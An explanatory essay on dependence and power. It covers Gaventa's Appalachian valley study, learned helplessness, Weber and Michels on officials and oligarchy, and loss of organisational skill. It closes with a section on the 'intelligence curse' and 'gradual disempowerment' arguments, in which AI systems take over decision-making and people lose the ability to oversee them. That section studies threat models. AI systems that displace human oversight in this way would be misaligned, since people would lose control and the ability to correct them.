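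Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied similar reasoning to organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Under their *resource dependence theory*, an organisation tends to comply with whoever controls the resources it needs. Jaquette traces the theory to Emerson in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*. An organisation's dependence on a supplier rises with the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over who gets it, and the lack of other suppliers. An inexpensive resource can still be important. For example, an office spends little on electricity but cannot work without it.

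Pfeffer and Salancik also described how organisations try to escape outside control. They may diversify, merge with a supplier, or give an important outsider a seat on the board. They can also hide what they are doing, since an outsider cannot enforce a demand without seeing whether the organisation has complied. Individuals have fewer of these options, as a household cannot, for example, merge with its landlord.

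### A valley with one owner

In *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982; first published in 1980), the political scientist John Gaventa studied a community with hardly any of these options, the Clear Fork Valley in the Appalachian mountains on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. He asked why people there seemed to accept glaring inequality, and under what conditions they began to rebel.

*In Appalachia*, a 1973 article in Southern Exposure, describes the valley around the time of his research. The American Association, a London-based company, owned about 85% of the land, or 50,000 acres. Mining firms leased the coal from it, built the houses and owned the stores. Mining jobs in the county fell from 1,230 in 1952 to 282 in 1958 as deep mines closed. Strip mining, which blasts away the side or top of a mountain, continued with far fewer workers.

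This made the relationship extremely unequal. Residents needed the company's land if they wanted to stay, but the company no longer needed many of them as miners. Its chairman controlled an estimated 88 companies, and this one made up about 0.5 per cent of his estimated wealth. Threatening to leave was useless because the local manager openly wanted people off the land. The company was in much the same position as a ruler with oil revenue.

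Residents had plenty to complain about:

- **How the company got the land.** It acquired about 80,000 acres in the region around 1890, some of it for 50 cents or a dollar an acre. Residents said its agents had burned out people who refused to sell, or had them jailed and then offered bail in exchange for their land. These stories come from oral history, and many courthouse records have burned or disappeared. The surviving deeds show valid titles.
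- **Taxes.** In 1970 the company owned 17% of the surface of Claiborne County, Tennessee, and perhaps 90% of its coal, but paid only 3% of local revenue.
- **Strip mining.** It filled streams with silt and ruined gardens. A retired miner, Lewis Lowe, could grow almost nothing on his half-acre.
- **Evictions.** Before Lowe bought that half-acre, the company had evicted him twice to make way for strip mining. It once gave him, his wife and their six children three days' notice in winter.

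### How the company stayed unchallenged

The company and its allies won most of the open contests. Citizens organised to demand that officials enforce the tax law, but the county still valued vast coal reserves at $25 an acre, less than its cheapest farmland. Miners had also learned from defeat in the early 1930s, when armed deputies and company guards helped break a strike by a communist-led union in the area.

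A community development council spent five years looking for land to build homes and industry on, but the company would not even consider releasing half an acre for a clinic. Nader reports in *Coal Country, Scarred Area* that many churches stood on coal land and took contributions from coal companies, and that most would not let residents hold meetings there. One less cautious church burned down in 1975. A nursery and a clinic also burned down, and nobody caught the arsonists. Nader doesn't establish who was responsible, but people could reasonably have concluded that organising was dangerous.

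Gaventa thought that each defeat made the next challenge less likely. Knowt's *Power and Powerlessness*, a set of study notes on the first chapter of his book, describes how people who keep losing come to expect defeat and stop trying. Their inaction then lets the powerful side strengthen the barriers against them and spread flattering ideas about itself, which make a challenge seem even more hopeless. In *Beyond the Prepositions* (2020), Gaventa summarises the result as a sense of powerlessness and an acceptance of the unjust status quo.

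The historical record contains some signs of acceptance. In 1891, during a boom that the company had financed in the nearby town of Middlesborough, a large crowd met for three hours to thank the company's officers. But nearly everybody in the town depended on the company for business or work, so it is hard to say how many in the crowd were sincere.

The valley's miners also depended on their union for pensions and medical care. In 1972 the union's members nationwide voted out their president, Tony Boyle, whom a court later convicted of ordering a rival's murder. Miners in the district that included the valley largely stayed loyal to him. They may have sincerely preferred Boyle, but they may also have stayed loyal because they depended on the union and because officials from their own district had helped arrange the murder.

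### When the company's hold weakened

The first direct challenges to the American Association came in the early 1970s, while it still owned the land. They came more from new help and information than from any weakness in the company. Students from Vanderbilt University helped document who owned the coal and how little tax the owners paid. Save Our Cumberland Mountains, a citizens' group with about 200 members by 1973, began to contest the taxes and the strip mining. The development council finally got some company land.

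Residents also found that they could embarrass the owner. After a British television documentary brought the American Association bad publicity in Britain, it sold its land to J.M. Huber, an American company. Huber said it would sell an acre or two here and there. Nader thought Huber wanted to placate people living near the strip mines and separate them from the protesters, and reported that little land had changed hands. The price was at least $500 an acre, in an area where Huber's predecessor had paid as little as 50 cents.

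The organising outlasted the company. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (Gaventa, 2018), a conference paper looking back at Gaventa's study, describes how Save Our Cumberland Mountains and a similar Kentucky group grew into statewide organisations. Other residents created a community land trust. But poverty persisted, and outside companies still controlled the land. *Power and Just Transitions* (Gaventa and Schwartzman, 2026) follows the valley through the decline of coal and finds that new forms of power emerged while old ones remained.

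Protest can shrink as an owner weakens. *Transition to What?* describes how a militant movement against the harms of coal mining in nearby West Virginia shrank over a decade while the industry declined. Protesters may have had less to fight, or the fight may have seemed less urgent than finding new jobs. In Emerson's terms, people who depend less on an owner have less reason to influence what it does.

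### The dispute over silence

Political scientists disagree about whether silence like the valley's is evidence of power at all. Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961) examined whose proposals won in actual disputes in New Haven and found that different people prevailed on different issues. Nelson Polsby likewise recommended studying who takes part in decisions, who gains and who prevails. This method relies on observable evidence, but it assumes that people with a serious grievance will usually raise it, so those who stay at home appear uninterested.

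Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that some people use their power to keep issues from coming up. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting and then says nothing. The professor may fear seeming disloyal or expect no support from colleagues. A researcher who only counted votes at the meeting would miss the dispute. Polsby and others replied that infinitely many things do not happen, so a researcher needs a principled way to choose which ones to explain.

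Bachrach and Baratz looked for grievances, including hidden ones. Lukes argued that the most effective power keeps people from having grievances at all. A company might do this by controlling what people read and learn. People might also lack grievances because they grew up unable to imagine any other arrangement. For Lukes, A exercises power over B by affecting B against B's interests, even if B does not object.

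The trouble is that somebody has to decide what B's interests are. Suppose a miner says the company has been good to the valley. An observer who dislikes the company can answer that it has shaped the miner's beliefs. If the observer treats complaints as proof of a grievance and praise as proof that the company controls people's minds, no evidence could count against the observer's view. Dismissing what adults say they want is also condescending.

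James Scott's *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) distinguishes two versions of false consciousness. In the "thick" version, people believe in the values that justify their low position, while in the "thin" version they believe only that it is inevitable. Scott doubted the thick version and thought subordinate groups often criticise the powerful in private while deferring to them in public. The thin version is much closer to defeat than to consent, and an observer can apply it without overruling anyone's wishes.

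### Comparing places and times

Gaventa answered the objection by looking for evidence of what people would do if they were less dependent. According to Knowt's notes, he proposed comparing similar groups under different power relations and watching the same group when power over it weakened or outside help arrived. A researcher should also trace how an apparent agreement came about. If none of this shows that power is at work, the researcher should accept that people may really agree with how things are.

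*The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), by Matthew Crenson, compares East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that both had badly polluted air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed pollution controls in 1949. Gary depended mainly on one, U.S. Steel, and did not act until 1962, although the company had hardly campaigned on the question. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel's reputation for power had been enough to discourage anyone from raising the issue.

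Lukes thought this a strong case because it is safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned. But they might accept dirty air to protect their jobs, and residents of a city with one big employer have more reason to do so. That would be a considered choice, made under conditions that the employer had largely created. It would reflect their dependence on the employer, without any change in what they wanted.

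The history of the Clear Fork Valley supports a similar reading. Residents told their families that the company had stolen their land, and they still spoke of it with anger decades later. This grievance existed before the organisers of the 1970s began their work. There is less evidence that many residents came to believe the company deserved the land. Fear and expected defeat explain most of the silence Gaventa described, and shaped preferences seem to add little.

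The students and organisers brought ideas as well as help, which weakens the comparison over time. Someone who thinks residents had been content could say that outsiders persuaded them to be angry. Gaventa's original account may also have overstated how quiet the valley was. Scott criticised it for playing down resistance, and Gaventa later accepted that he had missed some of it.

### Lessons from a welfare office

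Joe Soss's *Lessons of Welfare* (1999) gives more direct evidence on how people learn to keep quiet. Soss compared two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which Congress has since replaced, supported poor parents, mostly single mothers. Social Security Disability Insurance (SSDI) supports people with a work history who can no longer work because of a disability. Soss interviewed about 50 recipients in depth and analysed a national survey.

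AFDC recipients dealt with caseworkers who could call them in at short notice, question them about their private lives and cut off their benefits. Many had complaints but thought raising them would be futile or provoke the caseworker. SSDI recipients usually contacted the agency when they needed something, and were more likely to find that it responded.

AFDC and SSDI recipients both treated the agency they dealt with as an example of how government works in general. AFDC recipients therefore tended to conclude that officials would not listen to people like them. In the national survey, they were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, but SSDI recipients were not.

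The two groups differed in age, work history and family situation, and Soss could adjust for only some of this. But even within AFDC, mothers who also had children in Head Start, a preschool programme that invites parents to join its governing councils, were more positive than the other mothers about the value of speaking up. Mothers who chose Head Start may have been more confident already, but a larger survey analysis by Sarah Bruch, Myra Marx Ferree and Soss (2010) found the same pattern in civic life, where parents in the successor to AFDC took part less and parents in Head Start took part more.

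These recipients knew a great deal about the agency, and each complaint concerned their own benefits, so they were not rationally ignorant in Downs's sense. They had learned that speaking up did not work.

### What dogs and rats learned

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this lesson in animals. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock* (1967), Martin Seligman and Steven Maier put three groups of dogs in harnesses. The first group received electric shocks that they could end by pressing a panel with their heads. The second received shocks of the same length but could not stop them, and the third received none.

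A day later, each dog could escape shocks by jumping a low barrier. Six of the eight dogs in the second group failed to escape in at least nine of ten trials, compared with one of the eight that had received no earlier shocks and none of those that had been able to stop them. The shocks alone could not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs in the second group had learned that their actions had no effect, and called this *learned helplessness*. Dogs that had practised jumping the barrier before the uncontrollable shocks did not become helpless.

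Fifty years later, Maier and Seligman reversed part of this explanation. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), they reviewed studies of the rat brain and concluded that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged distress, and that the animal instead learns that it has control. A region at the front of the brain detects that an action works, then holds back the deeper region that produces passivity. When researchers switched off the front region, rats that could stop the shocks became as passive as those that could not.

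If people work in a similar way, removing a dominant owner would not be enough to make them active. They would also need some experience of getting results, as the parents did on Head Start councils and the valley residents did when they won a piece of land. This would also explain why having participated successfully in the past might protect people through a later period of defeat.

But the comparison with politics is loose. In the early experiments on dogs, the effect of a single session usually wore off within a few days, whereas the valley seemed quiet for decades. Something must have kept renewing the residents' silence, such as further evictions or the stories parents told. People also learn from what happens to others and, unlike the dogs, can organise.

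The most important difference is that the dogs were wrong not to try to escape, because by the time of the test they could. A tenant who expects the company to win may be right, and then silence is a sensible response that involves no damage to the tenant's ability to learn. But Donald Hiroto (1974) found that students who could not stop a loud noise later did worse at stopping one they could control, so people can make the dogs' mistake. We cannot learn from animal experiments how often they make it in politics.

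### Comfortable subjects and fearful ones

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville worried about a gentler way that people might fall silent. He imagined a future state that would provide for its people's needs, manage their main affairs and arrange their pleasures. It would be mild and orderly, and would cover society with small, complicated rules. People would still elect their rulers and console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. But they would gradually lose the habit of running their own lives, and Tocqueville doubted that such people could go on choosing rulers well.

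The people Tocqueville describes are silent because somebody looks after them. Nobody looked after the people of the Clear Fork Valley, but they were silent too. A kind ruler who lets people run their own affairs is a third case. Tocqueville was describing a danger rather than an actual country, so his account needs its own evidence.

A rough calculation shows how the motives for silence differ. Suppose that complaining takes a tenant $50 worth of effort and has a 10% chance of success, which would be worth $1,000. There is also a 20% chance that the company will evict the tenant for complaining, which would cost the tenant $3,000. On average, the tenant would lose $550 by complaining. If the company could not find out who had complained, the tenant would gain $50.

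A neighbour who owns a house cannot be evicted, but a complaint from this neighbour has only a 2% chance of success. The neighbour would lose $30 on average by complaining, and anonymity would make no difference. If the chance of success rose to 10%, the neighbour would gain $50 on average and should speak up. The tenant would need a chance of more than 65% if the company still knew who had complained. A third resident is content and has nothing to gain by complaining, whatever the odds.

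An observer could therefore tell the three apart by what happens when circumstances change:

| What the observer looks at | Content | Afraid of punishment | Expects to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk among family and friends | Few complaints | Many complaints | Many complaints |
| A new way to complain anonymously | Little use | Much more use | Little use |
| A neighbour complains and wins | Little change | Speaks up if the neighbour went unpunished | Speaks up |
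| The provider cuts its services | Complains | Stays quiet | Grumbles in private |

The tests have limits. People who are afraid may not trust a promise of anonymity, and many people are both afraid and resigned, as Soss's AFDC recipients were. The last row is the least certain. If Tocqueville was right that comfort wears away the habit of acting for oneself, contented people might complain about a cut but no longer know how to do anything about it.

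Statements of loyalty are poor evidence of consent unless the speaker could safely have said something else. According to a 1905 account quoted in Southern Exposure, the American Association had not always treated its 200 to 300 mountain tenants fairly, but they were "true friends" who helped to protect its property. Some tenants may have been grateful, but they also had reason to seem friendly because the Association could evict them. The same friendliness from neighbours who owned their land would be much better evidence.

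## How the ability to take control back is lost

Most people in the Clear Fork Valley knew what they wanted from the company but did not expect to get it. Members of a cooperative who have ignored the accounts for ten years, by contrast, may no longer be able to tell whether anything is wrong.

To take control back, members must be able to judge how well the manager is doing, and either run the buildings themselves or find someone else who can. They are probably less likely to notice losing the ability to judge, because someone who approves an overpriced contract may never learn of the mistake, while someone who tries to run the payroll and fails will find out at once.

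Both abilities fade without use. People forget, and a group can also lose a skill when the person who has it leaves, as the cooperative did when its retired bookkeeper moved away and no younger member had learned the job. The work also changes. If the manager replaces the gas boilers with heat pumps, the old repairs committee's knowledge of boilers is of little use, however well its members remember it. Members who stopped looking at the accounts could at first have caught up in a few evenings, but after ten years they might need a course in accounting.

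### The official and the amateur

In *Bureaucracy* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber compared a political master facing trained officials to a "dilettante" facing an expert. Weber thought this held whether the master was a king, a parliament or a whole people with the right to remove officials. The officials know the procedures and keep the files, and if they stop working, the public can hardly improvise replacements.

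Officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber gives the example of the Persian shah's treasury officials, who used a secret script for the budget. He also thought that officials resist a parliament's attempts to get information from its own experts, and welcome a poorly informed parliament when its ignorance suits them. An absolute monarch can be even weaker than a parliament, because all the monarch's information comes from the officials. In Weber's account, Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas.

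But Weber did not think being indispensable was enough to give anyone power, since slaves were indispensable to economies that relied on their labour. A whole administration is hard to replace, but the people at the top may be easier to replace. A ruler can replace an awkward official if others are waiting for promotion, and an invading army can keep a country's administration running by changing only its leaders. A cooperative with five trained office staff and written procedures could therefore dismiss its manager much more safely than one whose manager kept everything in their head.

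Rival sources of information also help. Weber thought that a constitutional king could control officials better than an absolute one, because people criticised the officials in public. He also thought that businesses knew more about their own fields than officials did, because a firm loses money when it makes mistakes. He relied on historical examples rather than a systematic comparison, and he left open whether the power of officials was growing everywhere.

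### Michels's argument about parties

Weber's officials served masters who had mostly never done the officials' work. The sociologist Robert Michels asked whether people who set out to govern themselves would end up in the same position. He had been an active member of the German Social Democratic Party, and used it as his main case in *Political Parties* (1911). Michels, in *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from that book, argues from four premises:

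1. **A large organisation needs specialists.** Ten thousand members cannot meet to settle every dispute, so they appoint delegates. The work then grows more complicated, and the organisation starts to pay people to do it full time.
2. **Specialists become indispensable.** A party cannot quickly replace a member of parliament who has spent years on taxation. Leaders can exploit this by threatening to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 Italian socialist deputies resigned after disagreeing with their own members about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three.
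3. **Members lose competence and interest.** They have jobs to do and see only summary reports. Michels thought that most were delighted to let someone else take the trouble. A party's enrolled members might number between a tenth and a thirtieth of its voters, and far fewer came to meetings regularly.
4. **Leaders use the party's resources to stay.** They controlled the party press and pressed their critics to publish only there. In some German districts, they took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses.

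Michels concluded that every organisation tends towards *oligarchy*, or rule by a few. He considered the technical need for leaders the main cause, more important than their ambition or the members' passivity. Later writers call his conclusion the *iron law of oligarchy*.

The third premise depends partly on how an organisation arranges its work. Michels described early leagues of Italian farm workers that let every member inspect the accounts at any time, partly so that members would learn bookkeeping and could take over the leadership. He thought this could work only on a very small scale.

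Michels was also suspicious of the school that the German party ran in Berlin for its future officials, because it widened the gap between leaders and members. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the movement or found jobs in it straight after the course. The other 40 went back to manual labour, and Michels remarked that such people were apt to be discontented with the party. But a party that wants its members to be able to judge its leaders might reasonably train more people than it employs.

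"Law" is too strong a word for Michels's theory. He wrote that leaders always suppress their members' revolts. When Ruhr miners went on strike in 1905 against their union leaders' wishes, he attributed the strike to months of agitation by those same leaders. If every revolt either fails or is put down to the leaders, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts only that full-time officials tend to dominate large parties. If this is only a tendency, we can ask what prevents it in some parties.

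### Two parties in a printers' union

The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America, had two parties that competed for its top posts. By 1922, members commonly accepted both as part of the union's life, according to *Parties in the Printing Trades* (Brewster, 1922). The Wahnetas were disciplined and had a definite programme, while the Progressives had little in common except opposition to the Wahnetas.

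The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset chose the union because it seemed to contradict Michels. He studied it in the early 1950s with Martin Trow and James Coleman, and they published the results in *Union Democracy* in 1956. Lipset (1988) recalls that they interviewed a basic sample of 434 men in New York, as well as shop chairmen and the leaders of both parties. They sampled whole workplaces so they could compare similar men in different surroundings.

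Levi, Olson and colleagues (2008), in *Union Democracy Reexamined*, list the main conditions that the study identified. Several of them weaken one of Michels's premises:

- **Skill.** Printers were highly skilled and educated, so their leaders had less of an advantage over them.
- **Pay.** Union officers earned hardly more than working printers. Losing an election therefore cost an officer little, and a defeated officer could go back to the trade as a well-informed critic.
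- **Independent branches.** Local unions ran many of their own affairs, so an opponent of the national leaders could gain experience and supporters there.
- **An occupational community.** Printers spent time together at work and after it, which strengthened their commitment to the union. They could also hear about union business without relying on its officers.

It is unclear how much each condition contributed. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* notes that the study mostly compared two factors at a time, so it could not measure the factors' relative importance, and that its findings may not apply to other organisations. Small size and equal pay may not be enough to stop one group from keeping control. A printers' union in Córdoba, Argentina, had only about 500 members, and its officers kept their ordinary jobs, yet one group ran it for most of its history and rarely faced organised opposition.

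Competition between parties is also very rare in unions. In *Union Democracy*, Strauss (1991) found only one other true party system in the literature, in a branch of an Australian ironworkers' union. The typographers' system did not last. Levi and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Stratton, which found that the union had drifted towards oligarchy. Strauss reports that Stratton partly blamed the merging of many small branches, and adds that a split between the typographers and the lower-status mailers did much to weaken the union's democracy.

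The dockworkers' union on the American West Coast is a more lasting exception. It has no permanent parties, and its members were not highly educated, but they vote directly on contracts and can recall their leaders fairly easily. The union also controls the hiring hall, where members used to gather every day to wait for work and talk politics, and where new members learned how the union worked. Levi and colleagues found that the union stayed democratic even after shipping containers transformed the job and reduced its membership.

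An organisation may need only a few capable members to keep control of its leaders. In American manufacturing unions around 1950, only about 2% to 6% of members usually came to meetings, except in skilled or very small branches. Strauss argues that a core of active volunteers can still check the leaders if opposing them is not too difficult or risky. On that view, a cooperative of 1,000 might keep control of its manager if a dozen members can read the accounts and do not owe their positions to the manager.

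### Knowing enough to use an expert

A cooperative with no such members could hire an accountant, but it would still have to choose one and understand the report. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that companies face the same difficulty with research done elsewhere. They defined *absorptive capacity* as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. A company's own research therefore leads to new products and also helps the company understand what other people discover.

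Cohen and Levinthal also described how a firm could become locked out of a fast-moving field. If it stops investing in its own knowledge, it does not notice new opportunities, so it sees no reason to start investing again. By the time it notices, catching up may cost too much. Hiring consultants only partly helps, because some of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, such as who does what and how its equipment fits together.

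The statistical evidence came from American manufacturers, which tended to spend more on research where useful outside knowledge was harder to learn. This supports the idea that firms do research partly to learn from others, but it does not directly test the claim about being locked out.

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington make a similar argument about governments in *The Big Con* (2023). They argue that an organisation learns by doing, so when a government pays consultants to do its work, the consultants learn instead. The government becomes less able to do the work itself, write a good contract or notice a bad result, so it hires consultants again. In 2020 Theodore Agnew, a British minister, complained that reliance on consultants "infantilises" the civil service.

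The consulting industry replies that it supplies skills governments need too rarely to keep on the payroll. England's Covid-19 Test and Trace programme, which the government built in a hurry in 2020, supports both sides. Few people would expect a health ministry to keep thousands of spare project managers in case of a pandemic. But Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the programme still employed more than 2,000 consultants in April 2021.

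Critics can also say that the argument reverses cause and effect, because a government may hire consultants after losing its skills for other reasons, such as pay limits or job cuts. Ian Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) studied 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that those spending more on consultants tended to become less efficient. This counts against the industry's claim that it saves money, although some trusts might have hired more consultants because they expected problems.

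Some consultants leave their clients more capable. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2013) gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free advice from a consulting firm, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The consultants taught the plants' own managers to track stock and quality, so the managers got the practice. The experiment suggests that a government should consider who learns under a contract as well as how many contracts it signs.

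### Congress and its experts

The United States Congress can ask anyone in the country for advice, but it now has fewer people of its own to assess the answers. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology since the early 1970s. The office had about 140 staff and cost some $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still has the right to this advice but no longer has the office's staff to produce it.

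Supporters of closing the office argued, with some merit, that members could consult scientists directly and that the office's long reports often came too late to affect a vote. But a member who hears from six scientists, two of whom work for the industry in question, still needs someone who can judge which of them to believe.

The same majority cut House committee staff by about a third. *Vital Statistics on Congress*, a Brookings Institution compilation, shows longer declines at Congress's other advisory bodies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, fell from about 5,300 staff in 1979 to about 3,000 in 2015. The Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, fell from about 850 to about 600. The GAO had recovered to roughly 3,500 by 2024, still a third below its 1979 level. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the GAO's budget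 by nearly half, but Congress did not adopt the plan.

Here the legislature dismissed its own experts, partly to show voters that it was willing to cut spending on itself, whereas Weber would have expected officials to keep the legislature ignorant.

Staff numbers alone cannot show that Congress lost control, since technology has made some research quicker and a smaller staff may be a better one. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower found that when the opposing party controlled Congress, presidents issued fewer executive orders if Congress had more resources. This fits the idea that an informed legislature restrains the executive. But much of the comparison is between the periods before and after the 1940s, when American government changed in many other ways.

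### When taking control back stops being worth it

A simple model shows why the timing matters. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented.

Suppose that the cooperative's members start with all the skill they need, and lose 10% of what remains in every year they do not use it. After t years, their skill is S = 0.9^t, where 1 means full skill. Rebuilding gets harder as skill falls, because fewer people are left to teach the others. Near full skill, one more percentage point costs £500. At half skill, it costs £2,000. In general, it costs £500 divided by S². Adding up all the steps from S back to 1 gives:

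cost of rebuilding = £50,000 × (1/S − 1)

Now suppose that taking control back would save the members £100,000 in total.

| Years without practice | Skill left | Cost of rebuilding | Worth it for £100,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | £19,000 | Yes |
| 5 | 59% | £35,000 | Yes |
| 10 | 35% | £93,000 | Barely |
| 11 | 31% | £109,000 | No |
| 15 | 21% | £193,000 | No |

The members' skill falls below one-third during the eleventh year. From then on, they do better to put up with the manager, even though they still have all the votes they started with.

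The members may give up even earlier, because people with less skill are also worse at seeing what they are losing. If they notice a share of the £100,000 equal to the share of their skill that remains, rebuilding stops looking worthwhile in the seventh year, when skill falls below 50%. For about four years after that, they could gain by taking control back but would not believe it.

Higher stakes delay the trap, but less than proportionately. If control were worth ten times as much, £1 million, and the members knew it, they would have almost 29 years instead of a little over 10.

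Letting a skill go can still be sensible. Suppose a finance committee could keep its members in full practice for £2,000 a year, or £20,000 over ten years, and this would save £93,000 in rebuilding costs if they needed to take over in year ten. The practice is worth paying for only if the chance of needing to take over is above about 21%. Members who trust their manager might reasonably put the chance lower.

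The trap depends on the assumption that rebuilding gets harder as skill falls. If regaining each percentage point of skill cost £500 whatever the starting level, the total could never exceed £50,000 and rebuilding would always be worth it. Taking control back would also be worth it if members could hire a new manager and an independent auditor for less than £100,000, as long as they knew enough to choose well. A later section covers how quickly people's skills fade when they rely on AI.

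### Rebuilding

Governments have recovered some lost abilities by hiring people who learned them elsewhere. By 2011 the British government had handed much of its computing to a few large suppliers, and a parliamentary committee blamed the poor results partly on a lack of skills inside government. That year ministers set up the Government Digital Service, which recruited programmers and designers and launched the GOV.UK website in 2012.

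HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, failed when it opened in October 2013. Contractors had built it, and officials had not realised how bad its condition was. A small team that included engineers from technology companies helped repair it within about two months, and in 2014 the White House created the U.S. Digital Service to bring more such people into government.

In both countries, plenty of people outside government still practiced the skill, so rebuilding was fairly cheap. The collapse of HealthCare.gov also made the need obvious. But a rebuilt ability can disappear again quickly. In 2025 the Trump administration turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service, the base for its cost-cutting campaign, and closed 18F, a similar team of government programmers.

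Recovering a skill costs much more when nobody else has it. The United States stopped making a secret material for nuclear warheads, known as Fogbank, and later needed it to refurbish old weapons. The GAO reported in 2009 that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency learned to make Fogbank again, but the problems delayed the work by at least a year and cost about $69 million.

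Congress has partly replaced the office it closed. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology assessment team, which has since grown to more than 100 people. The team does some of the old office's work, but it belongs to a larger agency with other duties and lacks the old office's governing board of members of Congress.

A group that appears to have lost its ability to exert control has sometimes only lost a way to use it. In 1989 the American government required the Teamsters, a large union of drivers and warehouse workers, to let members vote on their national officers. Labor Notes' *Democracy Is Power* compares the union's contracts with UPS before and after that change. The same leaders negotiated both contracts without a strike, and UPS was financially healthy both times. But in 1990, with the election campaign under way, they won substantially better terms than in 1987.

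Labor Notes campaigns for union democracy, so it is not a neutral source, and two contracts are not much evidence. Still, the members took no courses in negotiation between 1987 and 1990. If their vote made the difference, it gave experienced negotiators a reason to try harder. A cooperative whose members think they now know too little to control their manager might therefore try holding a contested board election before paying for accounting lessons.

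## The argument that AI will make most people unnecessary to those in power

Several writers now argue that AI could take away most people's bargaining power by doing the work for which governments, companies and armies have always needed people. UPS had to take the Teamsters seriously because it could not deliver parcels without drivers. In these writers' view, most people could end up like the residents of the Clear Fork Valley, who had little that their landowner wanted and lost most of their disputes with it.

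Three accounts from 2025 develop this argument. They differ on who would end up in control and on whether the public would stop paying attention or those in charge would bypass or mislead it.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the term *intelligence curse* by analogy with the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their people badly. They start from the view that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes and profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power, by voting or revolting. The argument then has four steps:

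1. AI becomes able to do nearly all work more cheaply than people.
2. Companies replace their workers, and governments get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI.
3. Schools, salaries and welfare stop bringing in a return, so governments and companies stop paying for them.
4. People without wages have nothing to bargain with, so they cannot make anyone start paying again.

Drago and Laine use the example of teachers to answer the objection that certain jobs will always need a human. Parents may still want human teachers, but somebody has to pay for the school, and a government that earns nothing from educated workers has lost its main financial reason to do so.

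The third step seems the weakest, because a government that needs no taxes may still fear losing power. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but Oman did far more for its people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog link this difference to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI would help a state detect such threats early and put them down, which answers the objection for dictatorships. They accept that strong democratic institutions might break the curse, so the argument is less certain where people can vote a government out.

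AI also differs from oil in that an AI company with competitors must keep buying chips and training new models, or its customers will leave. Suppose an oil state sells $100 billion of oil that costs $20 billion to produce, and keeps the other $80 billion. An AI company sells $100 billion of services, but spends $90 billion on computers, electricity and its next model. A 25% tax on its profit raises $2.5 billion, so the government would need 32 such companies to match the oil.

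This objection overstates the difference, since the $90 billion is income for chipmakers, builders and power companies, which also pay tax. A company without competitors could also charge more and reinvest less. Most importantly, a company can reinvest without needing people. If machines build the chips and run the power stations, it could spend every dollar it earns and employ almost nobody. The need to reinvest makes it less likely that a government could live comfortably on AI income, but it does little to protect workers' bargaining power.

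### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual disempowerment* is the thesis that AI could erode human influence step by step as institutions stop needing human participation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set it out in six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
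3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already profit from outcomes that are bad for people, AI will help them to pursue those outcomes more effectively.
5. Losses spread from one system to another, because money buys political influence and politics decides who makes money.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

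Armies show how people can influence a system without trying to. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it, and those soldiers come from the same population as the crowd. They may refuse, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. With autonomous weapons, the government would not have to rely on soldiers who may have family in the crowd. People could therefore lose this check on their rulers without losing any formal right, such as the vote.

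Competition can bring this about without anyone planning it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that presents Ball's own views and not the company's, OpenAI executive Dean Ball gives the example of a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, they and the owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. Owners who stop intervening have not yet lost anything, since they still collect the profits and can still step in. They lose control only if they can no longer tell how well the company is serving them, as happened to the cooperative's members.

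Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever while AI systems make a growing share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is close to what has already happened on a small scale in cooperatives and companies. Absolute disempowerment is much more speculative, because governments would have to let AI-run businesses keep land that people needed to live.

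A historian might object to the first claim, because being needed gives people influence only if they can refuse to cooperate. Rulers needed peasants and soldiers for thousands of years and mostly treated them badly. Plantation owners needed slaves, but as Weber pointed out, being indispensable gave slaves no power.

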